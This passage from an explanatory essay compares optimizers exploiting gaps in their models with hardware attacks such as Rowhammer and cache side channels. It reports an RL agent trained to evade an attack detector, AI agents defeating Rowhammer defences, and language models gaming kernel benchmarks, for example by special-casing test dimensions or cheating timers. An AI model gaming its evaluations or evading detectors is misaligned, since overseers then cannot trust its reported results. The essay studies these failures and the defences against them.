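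*A Few Remarks* traces such leaks to cases where several concrete states count as one abstract value. Digital logic has many such cases. In the MIT example, any output up to 0.5 volts counts as a 0. If a gate outputs 0.1 volts when a secret bit is 0 and 0.4 volts when it is 1, both outputs are correct 0s, but anyone with a voltmeter can read the secret.

A specification leaves some choices to whoever or whatever builds the system. Processor designers use that freedom for speed, a malicious programmer could use it to leak a key, and an optimizer uses it to raise the score. Thompson specified a steady voltage for each tone, which left his search free to produce it without a clock.

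Rowhammer is a different kind of failure because the chip violates its specification, under which reading one row of memory must not change another. A security proof for a program running on that chip may contain no errors in reasoning, but it assumes something false about the hardware.

### Knowledge, intent, direction and feedback

Attackers and optimizers both exploit a model's omissions and errors, but they find and use them differently.

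| | Evolved circuits | Timing and power attacks | Rowhammer | Kernels written by language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the hidden layer? | No | Yes, in varying detail | Partly | Probably, from training text |
| Intends to exploit it? | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Direction of the effect | Into the circuit, for the radio | Out to an observer | From one program into another's memory | From the candidate into its own evaluation |
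| Gradual feedback? | Yes, with a suitable score | Yes | Little before the first bit flips | Sometimes |

The difference in knowledge between an attacker and an optimizer is smaller than it looks. Kocher had to know how RSAREF multiplies numbers, but power analysis and Rowhammer require much less knowledge of the device. Knowledge matters most when conditions change. Someone who understands why a multiplication leaks information can look for the same weakness in other devices, whereas the oscillator that Whitley and colleagues evolved failed on other copies of the same chip.

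Intent matters most for leaks that do not raise the score. Training did not reward robot-control programs for using the fault that threw cans out of baskets, but a saboteur who wanted a rival's robot to fail would have good reason to use it. A search without intentions can still look as if it is responding to opponents. When Punch's physicists patched their model of carbon, the next run broke another physical law, although the algorithm did not detect the change.

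Noninterference covers all of these cases, although the direction of the effect differs among them. It usually means that a secret must not affect what an observer sees. The same definition can also require that a PC in the laboratory not affect an oscillator's output, or that one program's reads not affect another program's data. Whether a leak is harmful therefore depends on what it connects. Layzell's radio revealed no secrets, but a circuit that picked up signals from a computer handling a private key might.

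The parallel is closest for timing attacks and weakest for Rowhammer because the two give the attacker different amounts of feedback. A password checker's delays guide an attacker byte by byte, much as Thompson's score rewarded each small difference in the circuit's response to the two tones. A Rowhammer attacker sees nothing until a bit flips, because each refresh restores any cell that has weakened without flipping. The digital abstraction hides this partial progress along with the noise, so a search that doesn't already know the mechanism has little to guide it.

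### Automated searches for hardware flaws

Security research and the study of surprising optimizer solutions overlap when researchers use an optimizer to look for attacks. The researchers supply the intent by choosing a score that rewards an attack, and the optimizer needs no information about the layer beneath the abstraction.

*AutoCAT* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) applied reinforcement learning to attacks on caches, the small, fast memories in which processors keep copies of recently used data. A program can tell from the delay whether an item it requested was in the cache, so if two programs share a cache, one can learn from its own delays what the other has been using. *Efficient RL-based Cache Vulnerability Exploration by Penalizing Useless Agent Actions* (2025) credits AutoCAT as the first system to explore such attacks with reinforcement learning.

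Luo and colleagues set up a guessing game. In each round, the victim has a secret, such as which memory address it will use. The agent can read an address and see whether the response is fast or slow, let the victim run, or guess the secret. In some versions it can also remove an item from the cache. A right guess earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point, and each step before the guess costs 0.01. If the secret has two equally likely values and the agent guesses correctly with probability p after n steps, its expected reward is

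2p − 1 − 0.01n.

A blind guess at the start has an average reward of zero. A sequence of six steps has a higher average reward if it leads to the right answer more than 53% of the time, so even a weak leak can raise the reward, and training can improve on it.

The agent received no description of the cache, but it found working attacks in all 17 simulated arrangements listed in the paper. In one of them, the victim used one of four addresses, each with its own place in the cache. The textbook attack fills all four places, lets the victim run and then checks all four. The agent filled and checked only three, which is enough because if none of those has changed, the victim must have used the fourth.

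On three Intel desktop processors, the agent found attacks within several hours, and these attacks gave the right answer at least 99.3% of the time. Intel had not documented how some of these caches choose which item to discard. Luo and colleagues note that working this out by hand can take up to 100 hours.

Their most relevant result concerns the partition-locked cache, a defence that lets a program lock its data in place so that no other program can push it out. An earlier formal analysis had concluded that this was secure if the attacker and the victim shared no addresses, but its simplified model left out the record that a real cache keeps of how recently programs have used each item. When the victim reads its locked data, this record changes even though nothing enters or leaves the cache. The agent learned to request a new item twice after the victim had run. The record affected whether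 the cache stored the item after the first request, so the speed of the second request revealed what the victim had done.

Training took about an hour. The agent needed about 113,000 steps, compared with 23,000 for the same cache without locks, so the defence lengthened the search but didn't stop it. Human researchers had already published this attack, but the agent found it without being told about the record.

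Luo and colleagues also tested detectors. They trained a classifier to recognise the textbook attack, and it caught 99.7% of textbook attacks and 71.5% of the agent's. When they penalised the agent for being caught, the detection rate fell to 0.3% and the attack became about a quarter slower. In another test, they ended the round whenever the attack slowed the victim's own access to memory. The agent then combined two known attacks in a new way. Luo and colleagues extracted the useful part and adapted it by hand to larger caches. On real Intel processors, the adapted attack carried up to 71% more data per second than an earlier attack of the same type.

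They estimate that a brute-force search for a standard attack on an eight-place section of a cache would take about 369 million steps, while their agent needed about a million. But the method cannot show that a cache is safe, and most of their experiments used very small caches. In *MACTA*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2023) later trained attackers and detectors against each other. Their detectors caught 97.8% of attacks of a kind not used in training, but their attackers evaded a detector they had not trained against up to 99% of the time.

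*BLACKSMITH* (Jattke, van der Veen and colleagues, 2022) describes a much less guided search against Rowhammer defences in DDR4 memory. Blacksmith is a fuzzer, a program that tests a system with large numbers of partly random inputs. Earlier attacks had opened all their chosen rows equally often, which made the rows easy for the chip's defence, target row refresh, to detect. Jattke and colleagues wanted to try uneven patterns, but there were far too many to test them all. They calculated that an attacker could distribute 10,000 openings between two refreshes in more than 10²³⁴⁴⁷ ways.

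Completely random patterns caused bit flips in only 15 of the researchers' 40 memory modules, so they experimented on two modules to find out what mattered. On one, the attack worked best late in the interval between refresh commands, and opening the rows a few times in succession helped up to a point. The other needed longer patterns. The researchers described each pattern by how often it opened each group of rows, when it started and how many times in succession it opened them. Blacksmith chose these numbers at random within limits, which the researchers set by first running a version that counted bit flips and gradually favoured the values that had caused them.

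After 12 hours on each module, Blacksmith had flipped bits in all 40, while the best earlier tool had done so in 15. Such tests need specialised skills and outside researchers seldom repeat them, so the exact figures depend mostly on the original team's work.

Blacksmith failed on 3 of 19 low-power memory chips. Jattke and colleagues then studied the defence in one of them and found that it regularly left gaps of about 20 refresh intervals. They designed a pattern by hand to use those gaps, and it flipped bits. A little knowledge of the hidden layer had let them do what several hours of random search had not. In 2026, Saroiu, Wolman and colleagues reported in *AI Agents Can Defeat Security by Obscurity for Rowhammer Defenses* that AI agents could defeat weak Rowhammer defences no matter how much information about the design the researchers withheld.

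### Rich domains and their critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the 2000s, concludes from leaks of this kind that almost all real-world problems are "rich", or may be for all we know, because most things in the world interact with many others. He calls a domain rich if it has too many irregular possibilities for us to search for all the best strategies, and if its known rules do not let us prove that a given event is impossible. Tic-tac-toe on paper is not rich, but a game between two people in a room is, because a player can also bribe, distract or drug the opponent.

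Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, argues that we cannot hold all of an agent's possible strategies in mind when it acts in a rich domain. A perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a competent human, unless it can use its transistors as a radio, reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch the opponent. As a precaution that is not based on data, Yudkowsky proposes assuming at least a one-in-three chance that we cannot foresee a superintelligence's strategies, unless its options are about as limited as those of a machine that only reports what is provable in set theory.

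The circuits support part of this argument. Layzell could not have ruled out a radio from his circuit diagram, and a fairly small search found an attack that the formal analysis of the partition-locked cache had missed. But Layzell's circuits only amplified a signal that was already there. To join a wireless network, a circuit would have to exchange many correctly formed messages before it gained anything. A blind search would almost certainly never get that far, though an agent that already understood networks might. Yudkowsky says that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms could involve searches that are less competent than people but look where people have difficulty looking. Such anecdotes are therefore weak evidence about what a more competent agent could do.

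In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the related complaint that a recent book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares relies on vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence.

Critics with experience of computer systems complain in particular that people cite Rowhammer as though one hardware leak proved that no system can be secure. Real attacks are slow and unreliable, and they work only if the target runs the attacker's code. Many laboratories have reproduced Rowhammer, but the critics know of no criminal use of it. A real leak may still be useless to an attacker under ordinary conditions.

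The best answer to the critics is that these conditions depend on the attacker. Criminals may ignore Rowhammer because stolen passwords are cheaper. A company can refuse to run a stranger's code, but it cannot easily refuse to run code from an AI agent it uses to write and test programs. The critics' reassurance may therefore not extend to such agents. This does not show that an agent could carry out a reliable attack, and the critics are right to ask for the details in each case.

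Quintin Pope argues more generally, in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, that intuitions from computer security transfer poorly to machine learning. For instance, swapping two neighbouring layers of a language model does little damage, but the same change to the steps of a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it. His main point is that training normally involves no adversary. Attackers adapt to a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks, so it soon blocks almost none, but a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time does not get worse with use. Users do try to trick deployed models, but Pope points out that the models are not trying to trick themselves.

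Commenters on Pope's post agree that training is not an adversary, but reply that it is still a search for programs that score well on the training data, so developers have to think about what it will find. One commenter defines security as the study of systems that are "thinking back". Pope had joked about a parenting book based on security thinking, and the replies include childproofing a home as a counterexample. Yudkowsky replied only briefly, objecting that Pope had answered an unscripted podcast instead of his detailed written arguments.

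Pope's 99% argument is sound for a developer who trains one model and uses it. It is weaker if the developer trains 100 and keeps the one that scores highest on a test. If bad values do not affect the score, the chance of choosing a model with bad values is still 1%. But if models with bad values exploit a fault in the test and score higher than all the others, the chance rises to 63%, which is the chance that at least one of the 100 has bad values.

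AutoCAT shows that a safeguard can also lose its effect without a human attacker changing tactics. The detection rate fell from 71.5% to 0.3% because Luo and colleagues made detection part of the score. Pope could fairly answer that they were rewarding attacks, whereas AI developers reward useful work. But researchers who trained models to write faster GPU kernels were also rewarding useful work, and a third of the programs in one early run cheated the timer.

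The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Pope accepts that a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers did not want, would be a real adversary and would call for security thinking. He argues that researchers should focus on never creating one, since no safeguard is likely to withstand every hostile intelligence. Pope acknowledges that Yudkowsky also wants to avoid creating one, but Yudkowsky thinks this is much harder than Pope does.

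## Ways to close the gap or live with it

People who run an optimizer must decide how to handle the effects their model leaves out. They can forbid the search from using these effects, vary them until exploiting them no longer helps, check the best solution by other means, fix each leak as it turns up, or use the effects deliberately.

### Enforcing the abstraction

A designer could build Thompson's tone discriminator with a clock and a counter. With a clock that ticks a million times a second, the input stays high for about 50 ticks on the fast tone and 500 on the slow one. The circuit counts these ticks and classifies the tone as slow if the count passes 150, which puts the boundary at about 3.3 kHz. Small delays inside the cells don't matter as long as every signal settles before the next tick. A quartz clock might drift by 50 parts per million as the room warms, which would move the boundary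 by less than 0.2 Hz. In the evolved circuit, 12°C of warming moved the upper edge of the switching range from 4.5 kHz to above 10 kHz.

A clocked circuit needs extra hardware and time. The counter needs a quartz crystal and a register for every digit of the count, whereas the evolved circuit used 32 cells and nothing outside the chip. Thompson claims that a human designer would have needed significantly more silicon, though he concedes that a genius might prove him wrong. A clocked circuit must wait for its slowest path. If most signals in a block settle in 2 nanoseconds and one takes 10, every step lasts at least 10 nanoseconds.

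Gordon and Bentley's survey *On Evolvable Hardware* describes a "mounting waste of potential circuit behavior" as designers add layers of abstraction to cope with bigger circuits. The complaint is fair, but much of the wasted behaviour is in circuits that nobody could sell, because they would work on one chip and fail on the next.

Constant-time code applies the same remedy to cryptography. A password checker can compare all eight bytes every time, combine the differences into one number and check it only at the end. It makes eight comparisons for every guess, while a checker that stops at the first mismatch makes an average of 1.004 for random guesses. For the secret-exponent calculation that Kocher attacked, a program can multiply at every bit of the exponent and discard the results it doesn't need. For a 256-bit exponent, that takes 511 operations instead of about 383, or a third more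 work. Each multiplication must also take a fixed time, since Kocher showed that the extra multiplications alone do not stop the leak.

Such code relies on behavior that the lower layers don't guarantee. A compiler may put the early exit back, because doing so doesn't change the program's results. A processor with silent stores can leak a secret even from code that follows every rule. When hardware violates its own specification, as in Rowhammer, careful programming doesn't prevent the fault.

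Evaluators can also enforce an abstraction. Lin and colleagues banned extra GPU streams to stop programs from hiding work in them. The ban puts some legitimate programs at a disadvantage, because a kernel may have to beat a baseline whose method it can't reproduce without extra streams. Lin and colleagues accept this because kernels for large language models usually gain little from multiple streams.

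### Varying what the model omits

Thompson wanted to keep the unusual circuits, so he proposed to make them robust by changing how he scored them. He planned to test every candidate on about ten chips, taken from separate batches so that the chips would differ as much as possible. Heat pumps would hold the chips at different temperatures, and the supply voltages would also differ. A candidate's score would depend on how well it worked under all these conditions. The search would take no longer, because the chips could run at the same time.

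The plan was plausible because his circuit had worked at every temperature it was exposed to during evolution, and its population had adapted quickly to a new part of the chip. But he wrote that success was not certain, because no set of tests could include every combination of conditions. He returned to the problem in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998) and, with Layzell, in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000).

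Under the earlier formula for many small effects, omitted effects supply a fifth of a high score when σm = 10 and σe = 5. If they are all peculiar to single chips, averaging over ten independent chips divides their variance by ten, and their share falls to 2.5/102.5, or about 2.4%. If half of the variance instead comes from the chip's design and is the same on every copy, averaging doesn't reduce that half, and the share falls only to 13.75/113.75, or about 12%. Thompson's circuit looks closer to the second case, since most of it carried over to a new region.

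How the experimenter combines the ten scores also matters. An accident worth 100 points on one chip adds 10 to the average, which may be enough to win, but adds nothing to the lowest of the ten. Scoring by the worst result protects better against rare, large leaks. It also makes the search harder to start, because a circuit that has begun to work on nine chips scores no higher than one that works on none.

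Nick Jakobi, also at Sussex, applied the idea to simulated robots in 1997. In his "minimal simulations", the programmer first decides which few interactions between robot and world the behaviour should depend on, and models those reasonably well. Everything else in the simulation changes at random from trial to trial, so a controller that relies on any of it scores unreliably. The modelled interactions also vary a little, so that the controller tolerates errors in them. In one task, a small wheeled robot passed a lamp in a corridor and had to turn towards the lamp's side at the next junction. Controllers evolved in the simulation also did this with the real robot.

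Suppose a trick scores 100 points but works only when a setting, such as floor friction, falls in one particular tenth of its range. If the simulator keeps friction fixed in that tenth, the trick beats a controller that scores 30 without it, but if the simulator picks friction at random for each trial, the trick averages 10 and loses. Randomizing friction leaves the gap between simulation and reality as wide as before but removes the advantage of exploiting it.

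Roboticists now call this domain randomization. In 2017 Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects using only unrealistic simulated pictures with random colours, textures and lighting. It located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube in simulations with randomized physics, and widened the range of variation as the controller improved. Training took roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. The real hand solved about 60% of moderately scrambled cubes and 20% of the hardest ones.

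Randomization cannot vary an effect that the programmer never included. ANYmal controllers fell in all 80 episodes outside the learned simulators they had trained in (2026). The data used to train those simulators contained no falls, and changing the friction or the robot's weight would not necessarily have enabled the simulators to reproduce one.

Varying an effect also fails to stop an optimizer from exploiting it if every variation is still advantageous. An oscillator simulated with Euler's method gains energy whatever the time step. Drawing the step at random between 0.05 and 0.15 changes how much energy a twitching creature gains, but the gain is never negative. A creature that twitches fast enough to overcome drag at the shortest step also has a net energy gain at every longer one. The only real fix is a more accurate integration method.

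Cryptographers also randomize. To protect an RSA calculation, the key's owner picks a secret random number r, computes with y·rᵏ in place of y (k is the public exponent that reverses x), and gets

(y·rᵏ)ˣ = yˣ·r mod n.

Dividing by r gives the right answer. An attacker who knows y can no longer predict which multiplications will be slow, because the computer is multiplying different numbers. This technique, called blinding, requires a few extra operations. The computer still leaks timing information, but an attacker can no longer use Kocher's test to connect it to the key.

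### Checking the winner by other means

A search may need millions of quick, approximate evaluations, while the result needs only one careful check. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) used this difference in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes roughly n^ω steps for large n, and nobody knows the smallest possible ω. They lowered its upper bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177.

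They relied on an earlier theorem that turns the question into an optimization problem. Any set of parameters that satisfies the constraint

E + M·Ω ≥ 2^(ℓ−1)·log₂(q + 2)

proves that ω is at most Ω. E and M are long sums of entropies and logarithms that depend on the parameters, and Dupont and colleagues used q = 5 and ℓ = 4, which makes the right-hand side about 22.46. The previous record had about 25,000 parameters, and theirs had nearly 7 million. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers Ω, produced about 60% of the improvement. AlphaEvolve then rewrote the optimization program, and each new version ran for about five hours on one GPU and returned a value of Ω.

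The search used ordinary floating-point numbers, which computers round at every step. A point could therefore appear to satisfy the constraint while missing it slightly, and a search for a small Ω tends to end up at such points. For the final check, Dupont and colleagues converted the parameters to fractions and recalculated everything in exact arithmetic. Logarithms are usually irrational, so they replaced each one with a fraction slightly above or below it, whichever made the constraint harder to satisfy. The maximum entropies in the calculation have no exact formula, so they used an upper limit that they had proved. Any remaining inaccuracy could only make the bound look worse than it is.

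This removes the rounding leak for any point the search proposes. It is slow, but only the final answer needed it. The certificate still depends on the theorem and on a checking program that applies it correctly. When the paper appeared, its authors were still preparing to release that program and the solution, so outsiders could not yet repeat the check. The method also works only for goals that can be stated exactly in mathematics, which excludes making a robot walk or writing a useful GPU kernel.

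Candidate kernels are usually checked with tests that their author has not seen. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran seven language models on KernelBench and kept the fastest correct program out of five attempts at each problem. They tested these programs on the original inputs and on three altered copies: one multiplied by 3, one multiplied by 0.01, and one with the signs reversed.

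The reversed signs exposed a program that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. KernelBench's test inputs lie between 0 and 1, so the right answer is always the input itself. The program checked whether the input had the exact dimensions of the test and, if so, returned it unchanged, which made the program appear 374 times faster than PyTorch. For other dimensions it ran a proper kernel, so tests with different dimensions would not have revealed this.

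GPT-5.5's kernels were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch under the original rules and 0.88 times as fast under the new ones. Most of that drop came from switching on TF32, a faster and slightly less precise kind of arithmetic that users can enable in PyTorch with one line, rather than from catching cheats. On problems that combine several operations, Zhang and colleagues found that TF32 took the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it only to 0.85. The tests mattered more for single operations, where they cut the average from 1.37 to 1.17.

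Someone who knows the hidden tests could also defeat them easily. None of the four versions of the ReLU input contains both positive and negative numbers. A kernel could check the sign of one number, return the whole input if it is positive and all zeros if it is negative, and pass every test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could anticipate their fixed changes, and that a model allowed several attempts could adapt to the tests it failed.

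Zhang and colleagues looked for remaining hacks by asking two language models to inspect the 453 kernels that had passed the tests and still beat PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six. The researchers decided that two of these were legitimate and four (0.9% of the 453) were hacks, although they call all six hacks in an appendix. Another 42 kernels were flagged by only one model. According to the paper, eight of those 42 contain wrong algebra that happens to stay within the permitted error, so 0.9% looks too low as an estimate of how many surviving kernels are wrong.

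One of the four hacks shows a gap in the method itself. The task was to compute running products along rows of 32,768 random numbers between 0 and 1. These products shrink so quickly that the computer rounds them to zero after about 100 numbers. GPT-5.5's kernel filled the output with zeros in advance and stopped processing each row once its product reached zero. This is correct for finite inputs, since zero times any finite number is zero. But the measured speed is misleading. The kernel ran 4.3 times as fast as PyTorch while doing about 0.3% of the multiplications, and it would have to do all of them on numbers whose product stays above zero. Zhang and colleagues used the altered inputs only to test correctness and always timed kernels on the original ones, so their tests could not detect this slowdown.

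Generating the kernels again from a prompt that did not show the test inputs or their dimensions removed the four hacks. But such a prompt also withholds information that good GPU programmers legitimately use, since they tailor a kernel to the dimensions of its data. One of the two legitimate kernels was 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch partly because it assumed exactly 64 channels.

NVIDIA's SOL-ExecBench has many defences, each aimed at a known trick. The evaluator counts the running threads, waits for hidden GPU work to finish, and requires the output to be an ordinary array, not an object that computes its values later. It checks that nobody has replaced the timing functions. It also moves the data to a new address before every timed run to defeat programs that save answers. A language model checks each submission for patterns that these defences might miss.

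A more general defence uses physics. For each problem, Lin and colleagues calculate the shortest possible running time,

T_min = max(operations / peak speed, bytes moved / memory bandwidth).

In one example, a matrix multiplication followed by an addition, the limit is 0.06 milliseconds. If a kernel appears to finish sooner, either the limit is wrong or the timer missed some of the work, and someone should investigate. This check can expose a trick that nobody has thought of. But it doesn't catch cheats that stay above the limit, so a program that hides only half its work from the timer may pass. The limit also ignores the values in the data, so a legitimate program can beat it by using a shortcut, such as when the answer is always zero.

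### Patching and searching again

Most experimenters wait for a leak to appear, repair it and run the search again. This takes little work and targets the leaks that the search finds. NVIDIA did this before releasing its benchmark, by running optimizing agents on every candidate problem and dropping those whose wording the agents could exploit. The company still requires a person to review any program it adopts as a new baseline, because new exploits occasionally appear.

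A patch removes one source of e from the score but doesn't address the others, and it can expose them. Suppose one leak is worth 100 points and another 60. While both exist, every winner uses the first, so an experimenter who examines only winners never learns of the second. After the patch, the second becomes the best way to score. A patch can also add a new leak, as the Rowhammer defence behind LeakyHammer did.

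When a search finds no leaks, the earlier calculation for rare leaks gives an upper limit on how common they are. If a fraction p of candidates use some leak, the chance that n independent candidates all avoid leaks falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 10,000 clean trials, an experimenter can therefore be fairly confident that p is below 0.03%. But if p were 0.03%, a search of 250,000 trials would still meet a leak about 75 times.

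The leaks already found can be used to estimate the chance that the next trial will reveal a new one. A method devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good divides the number of leaks seen exactly once by the number of trials. If 10,000 trials turned up twelve different leaks, and seven of them appeared only once, the estimated chance is about 7 in 10,000. The experimenter should then expect about seven encounters with new leaks in the next 10,000 trials, even after repairing all twelve. If every leak had appeared dozens of times, there would be much less reason to expect others.

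Both calculations assume that the next search will draw its candidates independently and in the same way as before. Candidates in an evolving population are not independent, since they are closely related. Replacing a genetic algorithm with a language model, or one model with a better one, changes how candidates are drawn. The experimenter must also be able to recognise a leak, because otherwise a search that exploits one looks the same as a search that found none.

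If someone examined the winning solutions closely, a series of searches that turned up no leaks is decent evidence about further searches of the same kind and length, but weak evidence about a stronger optimizer. Only a proof or a physical barrier, such as running the candidate on a separate machine, can exclude a whole class of leaks at once. Even these have limits, because a proof relies on its own model and physical barriers are imperfect.

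### Using the effect on purpose

Julian Miller and Keith Downing proposed in 2002 that researchers stop evolving circuits on chips designed for logic and look for materials with richer physics, such as liquid crystal. They called this "evolution in materio". The search chooses voltages to apply to the material and the experimenter scores the output, so no one needs a detailed model of how the material produces it. The tone discriminator evolved in a material, mentioned earlier with the work on newer chips, is an example.

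Physical neural networks use a similar idea with a different kind of search. In 2022 Logan Wright, Tatsuhiro Onodera and colleagues trained three physical systems (a vibrating metal plate, an electronic circuit and a set-up using laser pulses) to recognise handwritten digits. Training a neural network normally requires knowing how each setting affects the result, but nobody knows this exactly for a metal plate. The researchers sent each example through the real device to measure the error in its answer, and used an approximate computer model only to decide how to change the settings. An error in the model makes a step less efficient, but the next measurement still comes from the device. Training entirely in the model would have left its errors uncorrected until the end.

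Effects that differ between copies can also be useful. Gordon and Bentley describe mobile phone filters in which manufacturing makes the components vary slightly. A search tunes each filter after production, so the maker can use cheaper parts and discard fewer filters. Security engineers use such variation as a fingerprint. Whitley and colleagues found that identical oscillators on different chips run at slightly different speeds, and a chip can compare pairs of its own oscillators to produce a number that is very hard to copy onto another chip.

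In all these cases, the experimenter scores the same physical object that will later do the job. An omitted effect that raises the score therefore also improves real performance, as long as the effect lasts. A filter that depends on its own faulty capacitor works well if the capacitor doesn't change, but a factory couldn't use that design to make a million copies. Layzell's evolved radio would not have been useful even as a radio, because it presumably needed nearby PCs that customers would not have.

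Users of such a device must retune it when it ages, warms up or moves, and cannot easily guarantee how it will behave in untested conditions. That may be acceptable for a sensor if a simpler, well-understood circuit monitors it and resets it when it fails. It is much harder to accept in a device that holds a secret key, because an effect that helps the circuit work may also leak the key to someone with an antenna.
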